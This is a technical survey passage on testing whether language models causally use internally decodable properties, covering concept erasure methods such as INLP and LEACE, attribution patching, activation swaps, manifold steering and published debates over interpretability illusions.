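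The rest of the network then runs as usual. The researcher measures a target behavior, such as getting the last digit of a sum right, and a control behavior that shouldn't depend on the property, such as naming capital cities. If performance on both drops equally, the ablation has probably damaged the network in general.

Removing a probe's direction doesn't necessarily remove the property. Suppose that e is 1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones, that s is 0.25 for large numbers and −0.25 for small ones, and that the hidden vector is

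h = (e + s, s)

The next layer outputs "even" if the first entry is positive and "large" if the second entry is positive, so it is always right. A least-squares probe for evenness learns the weights (1, −1), which recover e perfectly because (e + s) − s = e. However, the probe's direction is 45° away from the one the network uses to determine evenness.

Removing the probe's direction replaces both entries with their average, e/2 + s. This is positive for every even number and negative for every odd one, so the network still answers every question about evenness correctly. But the sign of the second entry now depends on evenness instead of size, so half the answers about size are wrong. Someone who tested only evenness would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use it.

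### Erasing every linear trace

After that ablation, a new probe could still read evenness from what remains. *Iterative nullspace projection* (INLP), introduced in *Null It Out* (2020), therefore repeats the step. Each round trains a linear classifier on what remains and projects out the directions the classifier uses, until no classifier does better than always guessing the most common class. In the example, the second round removes the direction (1, 1), which leaves nothing, so INLP erases size along with evenness.

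*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) introduces *mean projection*, which chooses the direction to remove using the class averages instead of a trained classifier. Even numbers average (1, 0) and odd numbers average (−1, 0), so mean projection removes only the first axis. In experiments on gender in word embeddings, one projection blocked linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the rest of the space less.

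Mean projection works because, as *LEACE* proves, equal class averages are exactly what keeps a linear predictor from beating a constant one on any convex loss. To see why unequal averages always leave room for improvement, start with a logistic probe that ignores its input and gives each class j its overall frequency p_j. The slope of the average loss with respect to the weights for class j is

p_j(μ − μ_j)

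where μ_j is the class average and μ the overall average. If any class average differs from μ, its slope isn't zero, and a small change in the weights improves the probe. For last digits, equal averages also mean that Φ_10 is zero, so this kind of erasure removes all the Fourier power at period 10.

Many edits make the class averages equal. The LEACE eraser is the one that changes the vectors least, in mean squared distance:

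r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here W whitens the space, P projects onto the directions in which the whitened class averages differ, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. With k classes, LEACE removes at most k − 1 dimensions. In the example, it subtracts e from the first entry and leaves (s, s).

| Number | Original vector | Probe's direction removed | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even, large | (1.25, 0.25) | (0.75, 0.75) | (0, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) |
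| Even, small | (0.75, −0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) | (0, −0.25) | (−0.25, −0.25) |
| Odd, large | (−0.75, 0.25) | (−0.25, −0.25) | (0, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| Odd, small | (−1.25, −0.25) | (−0.75, −0.75) | (0, −0.25) | (−0.25, −0.25) |

After mean projection or LEACE, the network gets only half the questions about evenness right, and all its answers about size stay correct.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used INLP to test which grammatical properties BERT relies on. BERT is a transformer that predicts words from the text on both sides. They removed one property at a time from the vectors fed to BERT's word-prediction layer. In the main experiment, the input included the word BERT had to predict, so its accuracy was 94% before any removal.

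| Property | Probe accuracy (most common class) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after INLP | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named-entity type | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
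| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probe accuracy hardly predicted the damage from removing a property, with a rank correlation of 0.085. Six properties are too few for a reliable correlation, especially when the number of removed directions ranges from 22 to 738. The phrase boundaries are better evidence, because probes decoded them far better than chance and removing them did no harm.

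The large effects are less trustworthy, because BERT's vectors have only 768 dimensions and INLP removed most of them. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the experiments. The table gives word accuracy after each removal, with the accuracy after removing the same number of random directions in parentheses.

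| Method | Dependency label | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7% (4.7%) | 14.6% (4.9%) | 73.0% (90.2%) |
| Mean projection | 79.5% (94.0%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 86.9% (94.1%) |
| LEACE | 86.8% (93.7%) | 71.0% (94.0%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

With INLP, removing random directions did more damage than removing the real ones for two of the three properties. This is less surprising given that INLP used 779 projections for dependency labels, and removing 779 random directions completely erases a 768-entry vector. With LEACE, removing the real directions always did more damage, but removing dependency labels reduced performance by only 7 percentage points instead of 85. BERT seems to use these properties, though much less than it appeared to in the original results.

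The choice of eraser also changes which layer a property seems to matter most in. When *LEACE* repeated the part-of-speech experiment one layer at a time, INLP removed 360 dimensions and did the most damage at layer 6, while the LEACE eraser removed 17 and did the most at layer 11. Part of speech is easiest to decode with probes at earlier layers, so BERT seems to depend on it most in a different layer from the one where probes decode it best.

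### Brackets, where the mechanism is known

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]), a task with a known solution. To produce the right closing bracket, a network has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. It doesn't need the depth, which is the number of open brackets.

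Linear probes could still decode the depth. In four harder versions of the task, they explained 71% to 89% of its variance, and removing their directions did not reduce accuracy. But when Sharma and colleagues blocked the single attention link from a closing position to the matching open bracket, accuracy on distant pairs fell by 96.7 percentage points. Blocking a random link reduced it by 1.4 points.

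They also removed directions used by a probe for distance within the nesting. Removing its two main directions had no effect, while removing two random directions lowered the score by 20 points. However, this probe was weak, with a correlation of only 0.35 between predicted and true distances.

The network may still use the probes' directions despite these results. The probes read the last layer's output, after attention has found the matching bracket, so removing depth there can only show that the final readout doesn't depend on it. Sharma and colleagues also removed probe directions from the vectors that the attention head compares to set its attention weights. Attention to the right bracket then fell by 0.78 to 0.89, from nearly 1. That test removed a large share of the network's dimensions (8 to 32 of 64), but it suggests that an earlier step uses some of what the probes decoded.

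### Taking a truth probe apart

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe that separates true from false statements in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. It has an AUROC of 0.98 even when the prompt tells the model to answer deceptively. Using a sparse autoencoder with directions d_i, called *features*, and strengths f_i, they split the score from a probe with weights w into one term per feature:

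w·h ≈ Σ_i f_i (w·d_i)

They ranked the 16,384 features by alignment with the probe, |w·d_i|, and separately by how much small changes in f_i affect the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Then they removed sets of 16 features and counted how often the model's answer flipped.

| What they removed | Answers flipped | Change in the probe's score |
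|---|---|---|
| 16 features chosen by alignment and activity | 17.6% | 40% |
| 16 features high in both rankings | 12.1% | 5% |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 16% |
| 16 features with the largest gradients | 5.4% | 6% |
| 16 random features | 0.8% | 0.2% |

Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the direction does affect behavior. Picking out the important features by alignment alone would be a mistake, because the alignment score ignores f_i, which determines how much a feature contributes to a particular vector. Removing 16 features chosen by both alignment and activity flipped almost as many answers as removing the whole direction.

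Tiwari and colleagues argue that the features high in both rankings account for most of the direction's effect. This seems doubtful, because removing those features changed the probe's score by only 5%. Much of their effect probably runs along other directions. Their advantage also shrank when the researchers ranked features on half the statements and tested them on the other half. In that test, these features flipped 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for features that only the probe ranked highly.

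The flips didn't make the model more honest either. In one test, 86 of the 90 flipped answers went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

### Readable and causal directions in vision-language models

In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models trained on both text and images. They subtracted a model's average vector for images from its average vector for text, then removed the resulting direction while the model answered text-only questions. In Chameleon-7B, accuracy at following navigation instructions fell by 27.6 percentage points, while accuracy on logical expressions rose by 5.6.

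BAGEL, another of the models, has one pathway for understanding images and another for generating them, each with its own text-image direction. A probe restricted to the understanding direction was right 73% of the time, but removing that direction did not specifically harm spatial reasoning. Removing the 16 leading directions of the same pathway lowered scores by 19.7 points on spatial tasks and 32.3 points on the logical controls. BAGEL evidently uses that part of the space, but the researchers could not separate the spatial information there from the other information.

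A badly estimated direction can also look unused. In Chameleon-30B, removing the text-image direction had no selective effect in any of 19 combinations of layers and strengths. The researchers then re-estimated the direction from real images processed by the model's own image tokenizer. Removing the new direction from the middle layers hurt performance on spatial tasks by 33.2 points more than the controls.

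Models can also differ in how much a decoded property affects their answers. Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, decoded the category above an organism, such as "cetacean" for "dolphin", with 90% accuracy in Llama 3.2 3B and 80% in Qwen3 14B. Shifting the vectors toward another category made Llama prefer that category 65% of the time, but Qwen only 12%.

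### Estimating ablation effects from gradients

Testing every part of a network by ablation takes one run per part. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in a 70-billion-parameter model reading 1,024 tokens. *Attribution patching* estimates the effects of replacing each of them from a single gradient computation. Let M be a measure of the behavior, such as the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one. If a is a component's activation and a′ its replacement, the estimate is

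M(a′) − M(a) ≈ ∇M(a)·(a′ − a)

If an activation is replaced with zero, the estimated effect is minus the gradient times the activation. Two forward runs and one backward run give the estimates for all components.

The formula assumes that M changes along a straight line, which fails badly when attention is *saturated*, meaning that nearly all of it goes to one token. With two tokens, the attention weight on the first is 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is the difference between their scores. At x = 6, the weight is 0.998 and the slope is 0.0025. If x drops to −1, the estimated fall in the weight is therefore 0.017, but the actual fall is 0.73. Kramár and colleagues fix this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using gradients only for the later steps.

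They also found that the estimate can miss a component whose two effects nearly cancel. Suppose a component raises M by 5.0 directly and lowers it by 4.8 through later layers, for a total of 0.2. If the estimate overstates the second effect by 4%, the estimated total is 0.008, and the component looks irrelevant. To fix this, they repeat the estimate with the gradient through one layer at a time switched off, then average the absolute values of the results.

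Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared estimates with exact measurements for 14 combinations of model and task. For the five most important components, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. In one case, an attention head in GPT-2 that ranked 7th by true effect ranked only 27th by the estimate. Most of the error came from how the rest of the network responds to the change, which the next term of the Taylor series approximates:

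½ (a′ − a)ᵀ H (a′ − a)

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of M. A large value relative to the original estimate is a warning sign. Adding the term usually helped, but for one task in Pythia-410M it raised the error from 22% to 47%. Taking the correction in five small steps brought that error down to 18%. On factual questions, even the stepwise correction left errors of 32% to 64%.

Exact measurements are still the best check. Kramár and colleagues run the real intervention on the components with the largest estimates, then replace random groups of the rest to check for large effects they missed. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that the error in a component's estimate tends to recur from prompt to prompt. On factual completion, corrections learned from a few exactly measured prompts cut the error in average effects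 by 75% to 79%.

It also helps to repeat the attribution after randomizing the network's weights. If the ranking of components barely changes, it reflects the input or the architecture rather than what the network learned.

A close match between estimated and measured effects is uninformative when the math guarantees it. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) points out that gradients near the end of training are small and noisy, so it uses *integrated gradients*, which average the gradient along the path from a to a′. Multiplying this average by the change in activation gives the exact ablation effect, apart from the error from approximating the path in steps. The match therefore can't support any theory of how the network works.

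Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, measured how much of the gradient of the prediction loss lies in probes' whole subspaces as Pythia models train. For part of speech, this share peaked early and then declined, while the property stayed easy to decode. The share shows when training was most sensitive to those directions, but a small gradient doesn't show that removing them would be harmless, for the same reasons that attribution patching fails.

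### When a used property looks unused

Ablation can miss a component because another one has the same effect. Suppose two components each contribute 0.5 and the network outputs "even" if the total is positive. Deleting either one leaves 0.5, so the output doesn't change. A researcher who tested them one at a time would conclude that both are irrelevant, but deleting both removes the signal. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that in such cases, replacing any one component's value with its value on a contrasting input can flip the output, even though no single deletion does.

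Sharma and colleagues trained four transformers to match verbs with their subjects. Blocking the link from verb to subject in the second layer reduced three of them to chance. The fourth also used a link in the first layer, so the researchers had to block both to reduce it to chance.

A property can also remain in a form that the eraser doesn't remove. In the bracket experiment, a probe decoded the type of the matching bracket from the last layer's output with 100% accuracy, but ablating the probe's direction did far less damage than blocking the attention link. The final readout needs the type to predict the closing bracket, and its only input is that output, so the type must have remained readable after the ablation.

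Even LEACE removes only linearly decodable information. Suppose an entry in the representation is 0 for odd numbers and either 1 or −1, equally often, for even ones. The entry averages zero for both classes, so LEACE leaves it unchanged, but two ReLU neurons can compute its absolute value and recover whether the number is even. A later layer can therefore make information that survives in this nonlinear form linearly decodable again.

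*Concept scrubbing*, also from *LEACE*, addresses this by fitting a new eraser at each layer after erasing the property from all earlier layers. Scrubbing part of speech raised the prediction loss of LLaMA 7B from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing the same number of random dimensions left it at 0.69. A cruder linear eraser raised the loss to 3.24, so using it would have greatly exaggerated how much the model relies on part of speech.

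### When an unused property looks used

Ablation can also do damage by giving later layers vectors unlike any they received in training. For example, the first entry of the vector (10, 1) carries no information if it is 10 for every input. But if we set it to zero and the network then rescales the vector to length 1, the second entry becomes 1 instead of about 0.1, so later layers receive a signal ten times too strong. Setting the first entry to its average, 10, would leave the vector unchanged.

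This may have affected the result for BAGEL's generation pathway. Halving the vectors' component along the pathway's text-image direction lowered scores on spatial tasks by 16.8 points more than on the logical controls. But about half the vectors' squared length lay along that direction, mostly because of an offset shared by all inputs. Once Zhang and colleagues subtracted the average, the share was 0.4% to 3.2%. The same intervention also lowered the score on a test of grade-school mathematics by 53.6 points, so at least part of the damage was general. Replacing the component with its average would help show how much of the spatial effect came from removing information.

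### Controls and better replacements

The most basic control is to remove random directions, but matching the number of directions removed is not enough. When a vector has a few large components, removing a random direction usually takes away much less of its squared length than removing a probe's direction does. For Chameleon-7B, Zhang and colleagues therefore also tried directions that removed as much squared length as the real one. Removing the real direction hurt spatial tasks by 15.2 points more than the controls, while removing the matched directions produced no such difference (−1.9 points on average).

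Elazar and colleagues added a selectivity check, unrelated to Hewitt and Liang's measure of the same name. After erasing a property, they gave the correct labels back to BERT as extra inputs and retrained only the word-prediction layer. If accuracy recovers, the missing property can account for the damage. Accuracy recovered to 92.7% for fine part of speech but only to 73.8% for dependency labels, so INLP had probably removed other useful information along with the dependency labels. Even a full recovery wouldn't prove that BERT had relied on the property, because the retrained layer may have learned to use the labels in a way that BERT never did.

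The replacement value matters too. The average is usually safer than zero, but it may be a value that never occurs, since an entry that is always 1 or −1 can average about 0. *Resample ablation* avoids this by taking the value from another input chosen at random. For the last digit, one replacement in ten would come from a number with the same digit, making the measured effect slightly too small. Even if each replaced part is realistic, the combination may not be. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that scores for groups of components change with the ablation method, so it makes sense to report results from more than one method.

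In the running example, a researcher could use LEACE to erase the last digit from the number embeddings, which removes at most nine dimensions, and test whether the model still gets the last digits of sums right. As controls, the researcher could remove nine other dimensions with the same total variance, and also test the model on a task such as choosing the larger of two numbers that differ by several hundred. If the LEACE erasure harms only the last digits of sums, and removing the other dimensions harms neither task, the model very likely uses the linearly readable digit. If nothing changes, the model may still be using a nonlinear copy of the digit.

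## Swapping and steering internal values

Erasing the last digit can show that a network needs it, but the only sign is that the network makes more mistakes, which many kinds of damage can cause. A swap tests a more specific prediction. If a researcher replaces the part of a hidden vector that represents 52 with the part that represents 71 from another run, the network should answer 71, which damage alone would rarely produce. But a swap can also succeed for the wrong reason, for example by activating a path through the network that is never active on real inputs.

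### How a swap works

An *interchange intervention*, also called activation patching, uses two runs of the same network. Suppose the base run computes 17 + 35 and the donor run computes 30 + 41. The researcher records the donor's hidden vector at one layer, copies part of it into the base run at the same layer, and lets the later layers finish the calculation.

The hard part is choosing what to copy. Copying single neurons works only if the property lines up with neurons, and often it doesn't. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns a set of directions instead. They have length 1, are at right angles to each other, and form the columns of a matrix R. If h_b is the base vector and h_d the donor vector, the edited vector is

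h_b′ = h_b + R(Rᵀh_d − Rᵀh_b)

Rᵀh lists the dot products of h with the learned directions. The edit replaces the base vector's coordinates along those directions with the donor's and leaves everything at right angles to them unchanged. Training performs thousands of swaps and adjusts R by gradient descent to make the network more likely to give the answer each swap should produce. The network's weights stay fixed.

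The two-entry network from the discussion of ablation shows why the choice of direction matters. Its hidden vector is (e + s, s), with e = ±1 for even or odd and s = ±0.25 for large or small. The network determines evenness from the sign of the first entry and size from the sign of the second. Take an odd, large base number, (−0.75, 0.25), and an even, small donor, (0.75, −0.25). A swap along the first axis gives (0.75, 0.25), which the network correctly classifies as even and large, since only evenness should change. A swap along the direction of the least-squares probe, (1, −1)/√2, gives (0.25, −0.75), which the network classifies as even and small. Both swaps change the answer about evenness, so only a test that also checks size reveals that the probe's direction is wrong.

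*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer that a hypothesis predicts. The hypothesis is a small algorithm with named variables, such as "add the numbers, store the sum, write it down". Under the theory behind the test, the algorithm describes the network if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes this theory as a common language for interpretability research.

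If the original sum is 52 and the donor's is 71, the swap should make the model write 71. A model that writes one digit at a time has to produce the 7 and then the 1, so writing 72 counts as a failure.

### How much of the effect follows the Fourier pattern

*Beyond the Readout* applies this test to Gemma 4-12B, a Google model that accepts text and images. The researchers gave it 5,050 additions and 5,050 subtractions with answers from 0 to 99, either as text or as a picture of the expression. They edited the hidden vector after layer 43 of 48, at the last position before the answer. For each combination of format and operation, they learned a separate *causal subspace* of 22 directions out of 3,840. Of the sizes they tried, 22 was the smallest that always kept at least 90% of the success rate achieved with 32 directions. After swaps in these subspaces, the model gave the donor's complete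 answer in 69% to 86% of cases.

Gemma's hidden vectors also have the decimal pattern. When the researchers plotted the vectors in the Fourier plane for period 10, the last digits formed a circle from about layer 35. To test whether this pattern accounts for the causal effect, they ranked the directions within each causal subspace by how closely each aligns with the Fourier directions, then swapped only some at a time. They ran the same test on Llama 3.1-8B.

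| | Llama 3.1-8B | Gemma 4-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Directions in the causal subspace | 16 | 22 |
| Share of the full effect from the 11 most Fourier-aligned | 84% | 23% |
| Share from the remaining directions alone | little | 7% |
| Average squared cosine of those 11 with the Fourier subspace | 13.1% | 2.6% |
| Steering along the Fourier directions makes the intended number the top answer | 52% | about 5% |

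In Gemma, editing the two halves of the subspace separately produces 23% and 7% of the effect, so most of the effect requires editing both together. A researcher who saw the circle and edited only the Fourier plane would have had almost no control over Gemma's answers.

The 84% and 23% aren't quite comparable, because 11 directions are more than two thirds of Llama's causal subspace but only half of Gemma's. Even Llama's "most Fourier-aligned" directions lie mostly outside the Fourier subspace, since a squared cosine of 13.1% corresponds to an angle of about 69°. The last row of the table is better evidence of a difference between the models, since it concerns the Fourier directions themselves. Tokenization may explain part of this difference. Llama writes any number up to 999 as a single token, while Gemma has to write the first digit and keep the second available for the next step.

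### The same numbers along different directions

If Gemma represented a number along the same directions whether it read the problem as text or as an image, a subspace learned on text would work equally well on images. To compare subspaces fairly, the researchers measured how much of the possible improvement over a random subspace a borrowed one achieves:

recovery = (borrowed − random) / (native − random)

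Each term is an interchange accuracy measured in the test format, and "native" refers to the subspace learned in that format. With the operation held fixed, subspaces borrowed from another format recovered 53.2% of the effect on average. Directions learned on images recovered 60% to 69% on text, while directions learned on text recovered only 30% to 53% on images.

The researchers then tested whether the two formats share the same geometry in different orientations. They took the change in the 22 text coordinates from base to donor, rotated and rescaled it, and added the result along the 22 image directions:

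h_b′ = h_b + R_image · αQ · Δz_text

Here Δz_text is the change in coordinates, Q is a rotation (possibly with a reflection) and α is a single number. They fitted Q and α on some expressions and tested them on others, in both directions between text and images.

| What the researchers fitted | Average recovery |
|---|---|
| Scale only | 0.6% |
| Rotation only | 71.8% |
| Rotation and scale | 91.4% |
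| Any linear map | 96.3% |

Scaling without rotation fails because the order and orientation of the learned axes are arbitrary, so the first text coordinate need not correspond to the first image coordinate. Random rotations also recovered almost nothing. Allowing any linear map improved the result only slightly, which suggests that a change in the answer has nearly the same shape in both formats, though the change is about a third smaller in images.

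Switching between addition and subtraction within one format matters less, with borrowed subspaces recovering 77.3% of the effect. Combining two of the maps to go from text addition to image subtraction, through a condition that shares one feature with each, worked almost as well as fitting a map directly (79.9% against 80.7%, averaged over all such pairs).

### Directions that affect only the next digit

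The shared geometry may only reflect preparation for the same output, since Gemma is about to write one of ten digits in every condition.

Only the differences between the ten digits' unembedding vectors affect which digit gets the highest logit, and these differences span a nine-dimensional space, the digit readout. The researchers rotated the axes within each causal subspace so that nine of them contained all its overlap with the digit readout and the other 13 had none. Swaps succeeded 70% to 87% of the time with the full causal subspace, less than 1% of the time after the digit readout was removed from it, and 34% to 79% of the time after nine random dimensions were removed instead.

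The 13 directions hidden from the readout still encode the number. The researchers aligned these directions between conditions using 80 of the 100 possible answers, then tried to identify the other 20. They picked the right number 75.5% of the time, compared with 38.3% for 13 random directions also hidden from the readout and 5% for guessing. But swapping only these 13 directions produced the donor's complete answer in 3% to 6% of cases.

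The explanation is timing. The researchers took the nine readout directions from one donor and the 13 hidden directions from another donor whose answer had the same first digit. In the table, 52 and 57 stand for all such pairs.

| Readout directions from | Hidden directions from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 52 | 52 | 52 in 79.9% of cases |
| 52 | 57 | 57 in 69.2%, 52 in 3.7% |
| 52 | an unrelated number | 57 in 8.9% |

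The first digit stayed the same, with a probability of about 0.96 with or without the mismatch. In a separate test, the researchers supplied the shared first digit and looked only at the model's next prediction. The second digit of the hidden number ranked highest in 77.6% of cases.

The edit reaches the second digit through attention. Later layers store vectors at the edited position, and the model uses them when it processes the next token. At layer 44 of that next step, the edit's effect hardly points toward the digit readout (cosine of 0.11 with the natural change), but at layer 45 the cosine is 0.72. So only a readout applied directly at layer 43 fails to detect the 13 directions.

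When the donors' answers differed in both digits, the model combined the tens digit of one with the units digit of the other in 51.6% of cases, such as writing 57 from 52 and 67. This is stronger evidence than an ordinary swap, because the combined number matches neither donor's answer. Swapping the readout directions alone produced the combined number 7.5% of the time.

Ministral-3-14B, a model from Mistral, behaved similarly but less reliably. Full swaps succeeded only 30% to 40% of the time. Replacing the number in the hidden directions made the new number's second digit the top prediction in 38.9% of cases, up from 5.3%.

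The experiments in Gemma distinguish three subspaces that are easy to confuse in a plot. The Fourier plane contains a repeating pattern, the digit readout contains whatever directly affects the next token, and the causal subspace contains what must be swapped to change the whole answer. The digit readout accounts for only about 10% of the causal subspace's squared length, roughly 40 times the share expected for a random subspace, yet no swap works without it. The Fourier plane is easy to see but has little effect when edited alone. In Llama, the Fourier directions have much more influence, so researchers have to measure these overlaps separately for each model.

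### Steering along a curve

An interchange intervention replaces one value with another in a single step. *Steering* moves the hidden vector gradually, usually in a straight line. If a network arranges its values along a curve, a straight path leaves the region where the vectors for real inputs lie. Suppose the days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. The midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is only 0.22 from the center, where the vector doesn't strongly indicate any day.

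Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested whether following the curve gives more natural outputs in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, a paper from the company Goodfire. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" and equivalent ones about months, letters and ages. At layer 28, they averaged the hidden vectors for each answer, reduced them to 64 principal components and drew a smooth curve through the averages. They fitted a second curve to the model's output probabilities on the same questions without intervention.

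For each pair of answers, they then moved the hidden vector from one average to the other in 50 steps, and averaged the resulting outputs over 16 prompts. The straight and curved paths are

h(t) = (1 − t)h₀ + t·h₁

h(t) = s((1 − t)u₀ + t·u₁)

where t runs from 0 to 1, u is a position along the curve, and s turns that position into a hidden vector. Along the curve, probability passed from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that aren't neighbors, and sometimes unrelated words became more likely than any day.

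The researchers measured how unnatural the outputs were by adding up the outputs' distance from the output curve over the whole path. The distance between probability distributions p and q is −log Σ√(p_i·q_i), which is zero if they are identical. The researchers also ran the experiment in reverse by choosing a path along the output curve and searching for hidden vectors that would produce it.

| | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
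|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation of outputs, curved path | 0.34 | 0.36 | 2.42 | 5.21 |
| Deviation of outputs, straight path | 0.93 | 1.09 | 6.95 | 13.49 |
| Reverse search: fit to the activation curve (R²) | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| Straight path: fit to the activation curve (R²) | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

On average, the straight paths deviated 2.8 times as much as the curved ones. Distances along the activation curve also correlated strongly with distances along the output curve (0.89 to 0.999), while the correlations for straight-line distances were weaker (0.36 to 0.89).

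The outputs are orderly partly because the curve from Monday to Thursday passes through or near the average vectors for Tuesday and Wednesday, and inserting the average vector for Wednesday tends to produce "Wednesday". A zigzag of short straight lines through the same averages might do nearly as well. A stricter test would fit the curve without Wednesday, then check whether the model still outputs "Wednesday" at the right point. The reverse search is better evidence because its target comes from the outputs, although the researchers restricted it to the first 32 principal components. Its result for ages is weaker, leaving about half the variation unexplained.

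Wurgaft and colleagues also steered within a 5-by-5 grid of arbitrary words, whose layout the model had to learn from the prompt. Moving along one coordinate of the fitted surface changed the grid position along that dimension but had little effect on the other. Tests like this help check that an intervention changes only what it should.

A concept may suggest the wrong curve to steer along. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) examined models that control robots. The vectors for the robot's wrist angle form an open arc, rather than the circle an angle would normally suggest, because the joint can't turn all the way around. Steering around a full circle would cross the gap in the arc and represent wrist positions that the robot never reaches.

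### Activating a dormant path

Makelov and two colleagues raised the best-known objection to learned subspaces. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a swap can change the answer through a part of the network that normally does nothing. Their simplest example turns an input x into three hidden values and then adds them up with weights:

x → (x, 0, x) → 0·x + 2·0 + 1·x = x

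The first value varies with the input but does not affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero. The third carries the signal. Suppose we swap along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which leaves out the third value. With a base input of 1 and a donor input of 5, the hidden vector changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. This matches the donor's output exactly, because the swap uses variation in the first value to change the second.

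Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. In the prompt, Mary and John go to the store, and the last words are "John gave a bottle of milk to", so the model should answer "Mary". The model's answer depends partly on a signal for whether the repeated name, John, came first or second. The researchers used DAS to find one direction for this signal in the residual stream and another inside a multilayer perceptron, which earlier work suggested had a negligible role in the task.

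The weight matrix after the multilayer perceptron's hidden activity maps 3,072 values to 768, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions of that activity don't affect the matrix's output. The researchers therefore repeated the swaps after removing the part of each direction that has no effect on this output. In the table, 100% in the middle column means the model no longer prefers either name on average, and higher values mean it prefers the wrong one.

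| What they swapped | Loss of preference for the right name | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All hidden activity of the multilayer perceptron | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the multilayer perceptron | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

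Swapping one direction in the multilayer perceptron had a much larger effect than swapping all of the perceptron's activity, which is hard to explain if the direction carries a signal the model normally uses. Most of the direction's effect disappeared when the part of it that the model ignores was removed. The direction in the residual stream passed the same check.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected that the check can reject good explanations. In the toy network, the third value obviously carries the signal. The part of its direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping only that part raises the output from 1 to 1.8, while the full swap raises it to 5, so the partial swap has 20% of the full effect.

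This calculation leaves the remaining direction at its shorter length. If we rescale it to length 1, as in an ordinary swap, the output is 5 and the third value passes the check. Wu and colleagues wrongly state in a footnote that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger. But the rescaled check also accepts the suspicious direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, because the output depends on only one direction, and both candidates become that direction once we remove the components that don't affect the output. The toy network therefore can't show whether the check works. GPT-2 is a fairer test, since its output depends on hundreds of directions.

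The reply is more convincing on standards of evidence. GPT-2 gets 91.6% of these sentences right, so Wu and colleagues consider a direction that flips 4.2% of answers a failure to find anything. They also criticize a second experiment, on factual recall, in which Makelov and colleagues learned a direction from a single pair of facts. Such a direction may only insert the one answer it was trained to produce. Wu and colleagues recommend training on many examples and testing on different ones.

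Makelov and colleagues defend using partial effects because several components often share a signal. Three components that each shift the preference by half would together change the answer. This is a reasonable argument against relying on flipped answers alone. But when Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they also found about 4% for the multilayer perceptron and 70% for the residual stream. The two groups disagree about whether "illusion" is the right word, but requiring high accuracy on new examples would have ruled out the suspicious direction under either view.

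### Maps that can fit anything

DAS uses a linear map, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require one. A more general method, which might suit curved codes better, applies an invertible function φ to the hidden vectors, swaps some of the resulting coordinates, and applies the inverse of φ. However, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak conditions, an unrestricted φ can match any network to any algorithm.

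A powerful φ can work like a lookup table. If every input has a different hidden vector, φ can map each vector to the values the algorithm would compute for that input. After the swap, the inverse of φ only needs to return some hidden vector that makes the later layers produce the required answer. All the computation then happens in φ, and the network only needs to be able to produce each possible output.

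This also happens in practice. On the task with Mary and John, Sutter and colleagues reached 100% interchange accuracy with language models that had random weights. They could also align the algorithm with trained models too small to solve that task. On another task, interchange accuracy exceeded 80% in small random networks.

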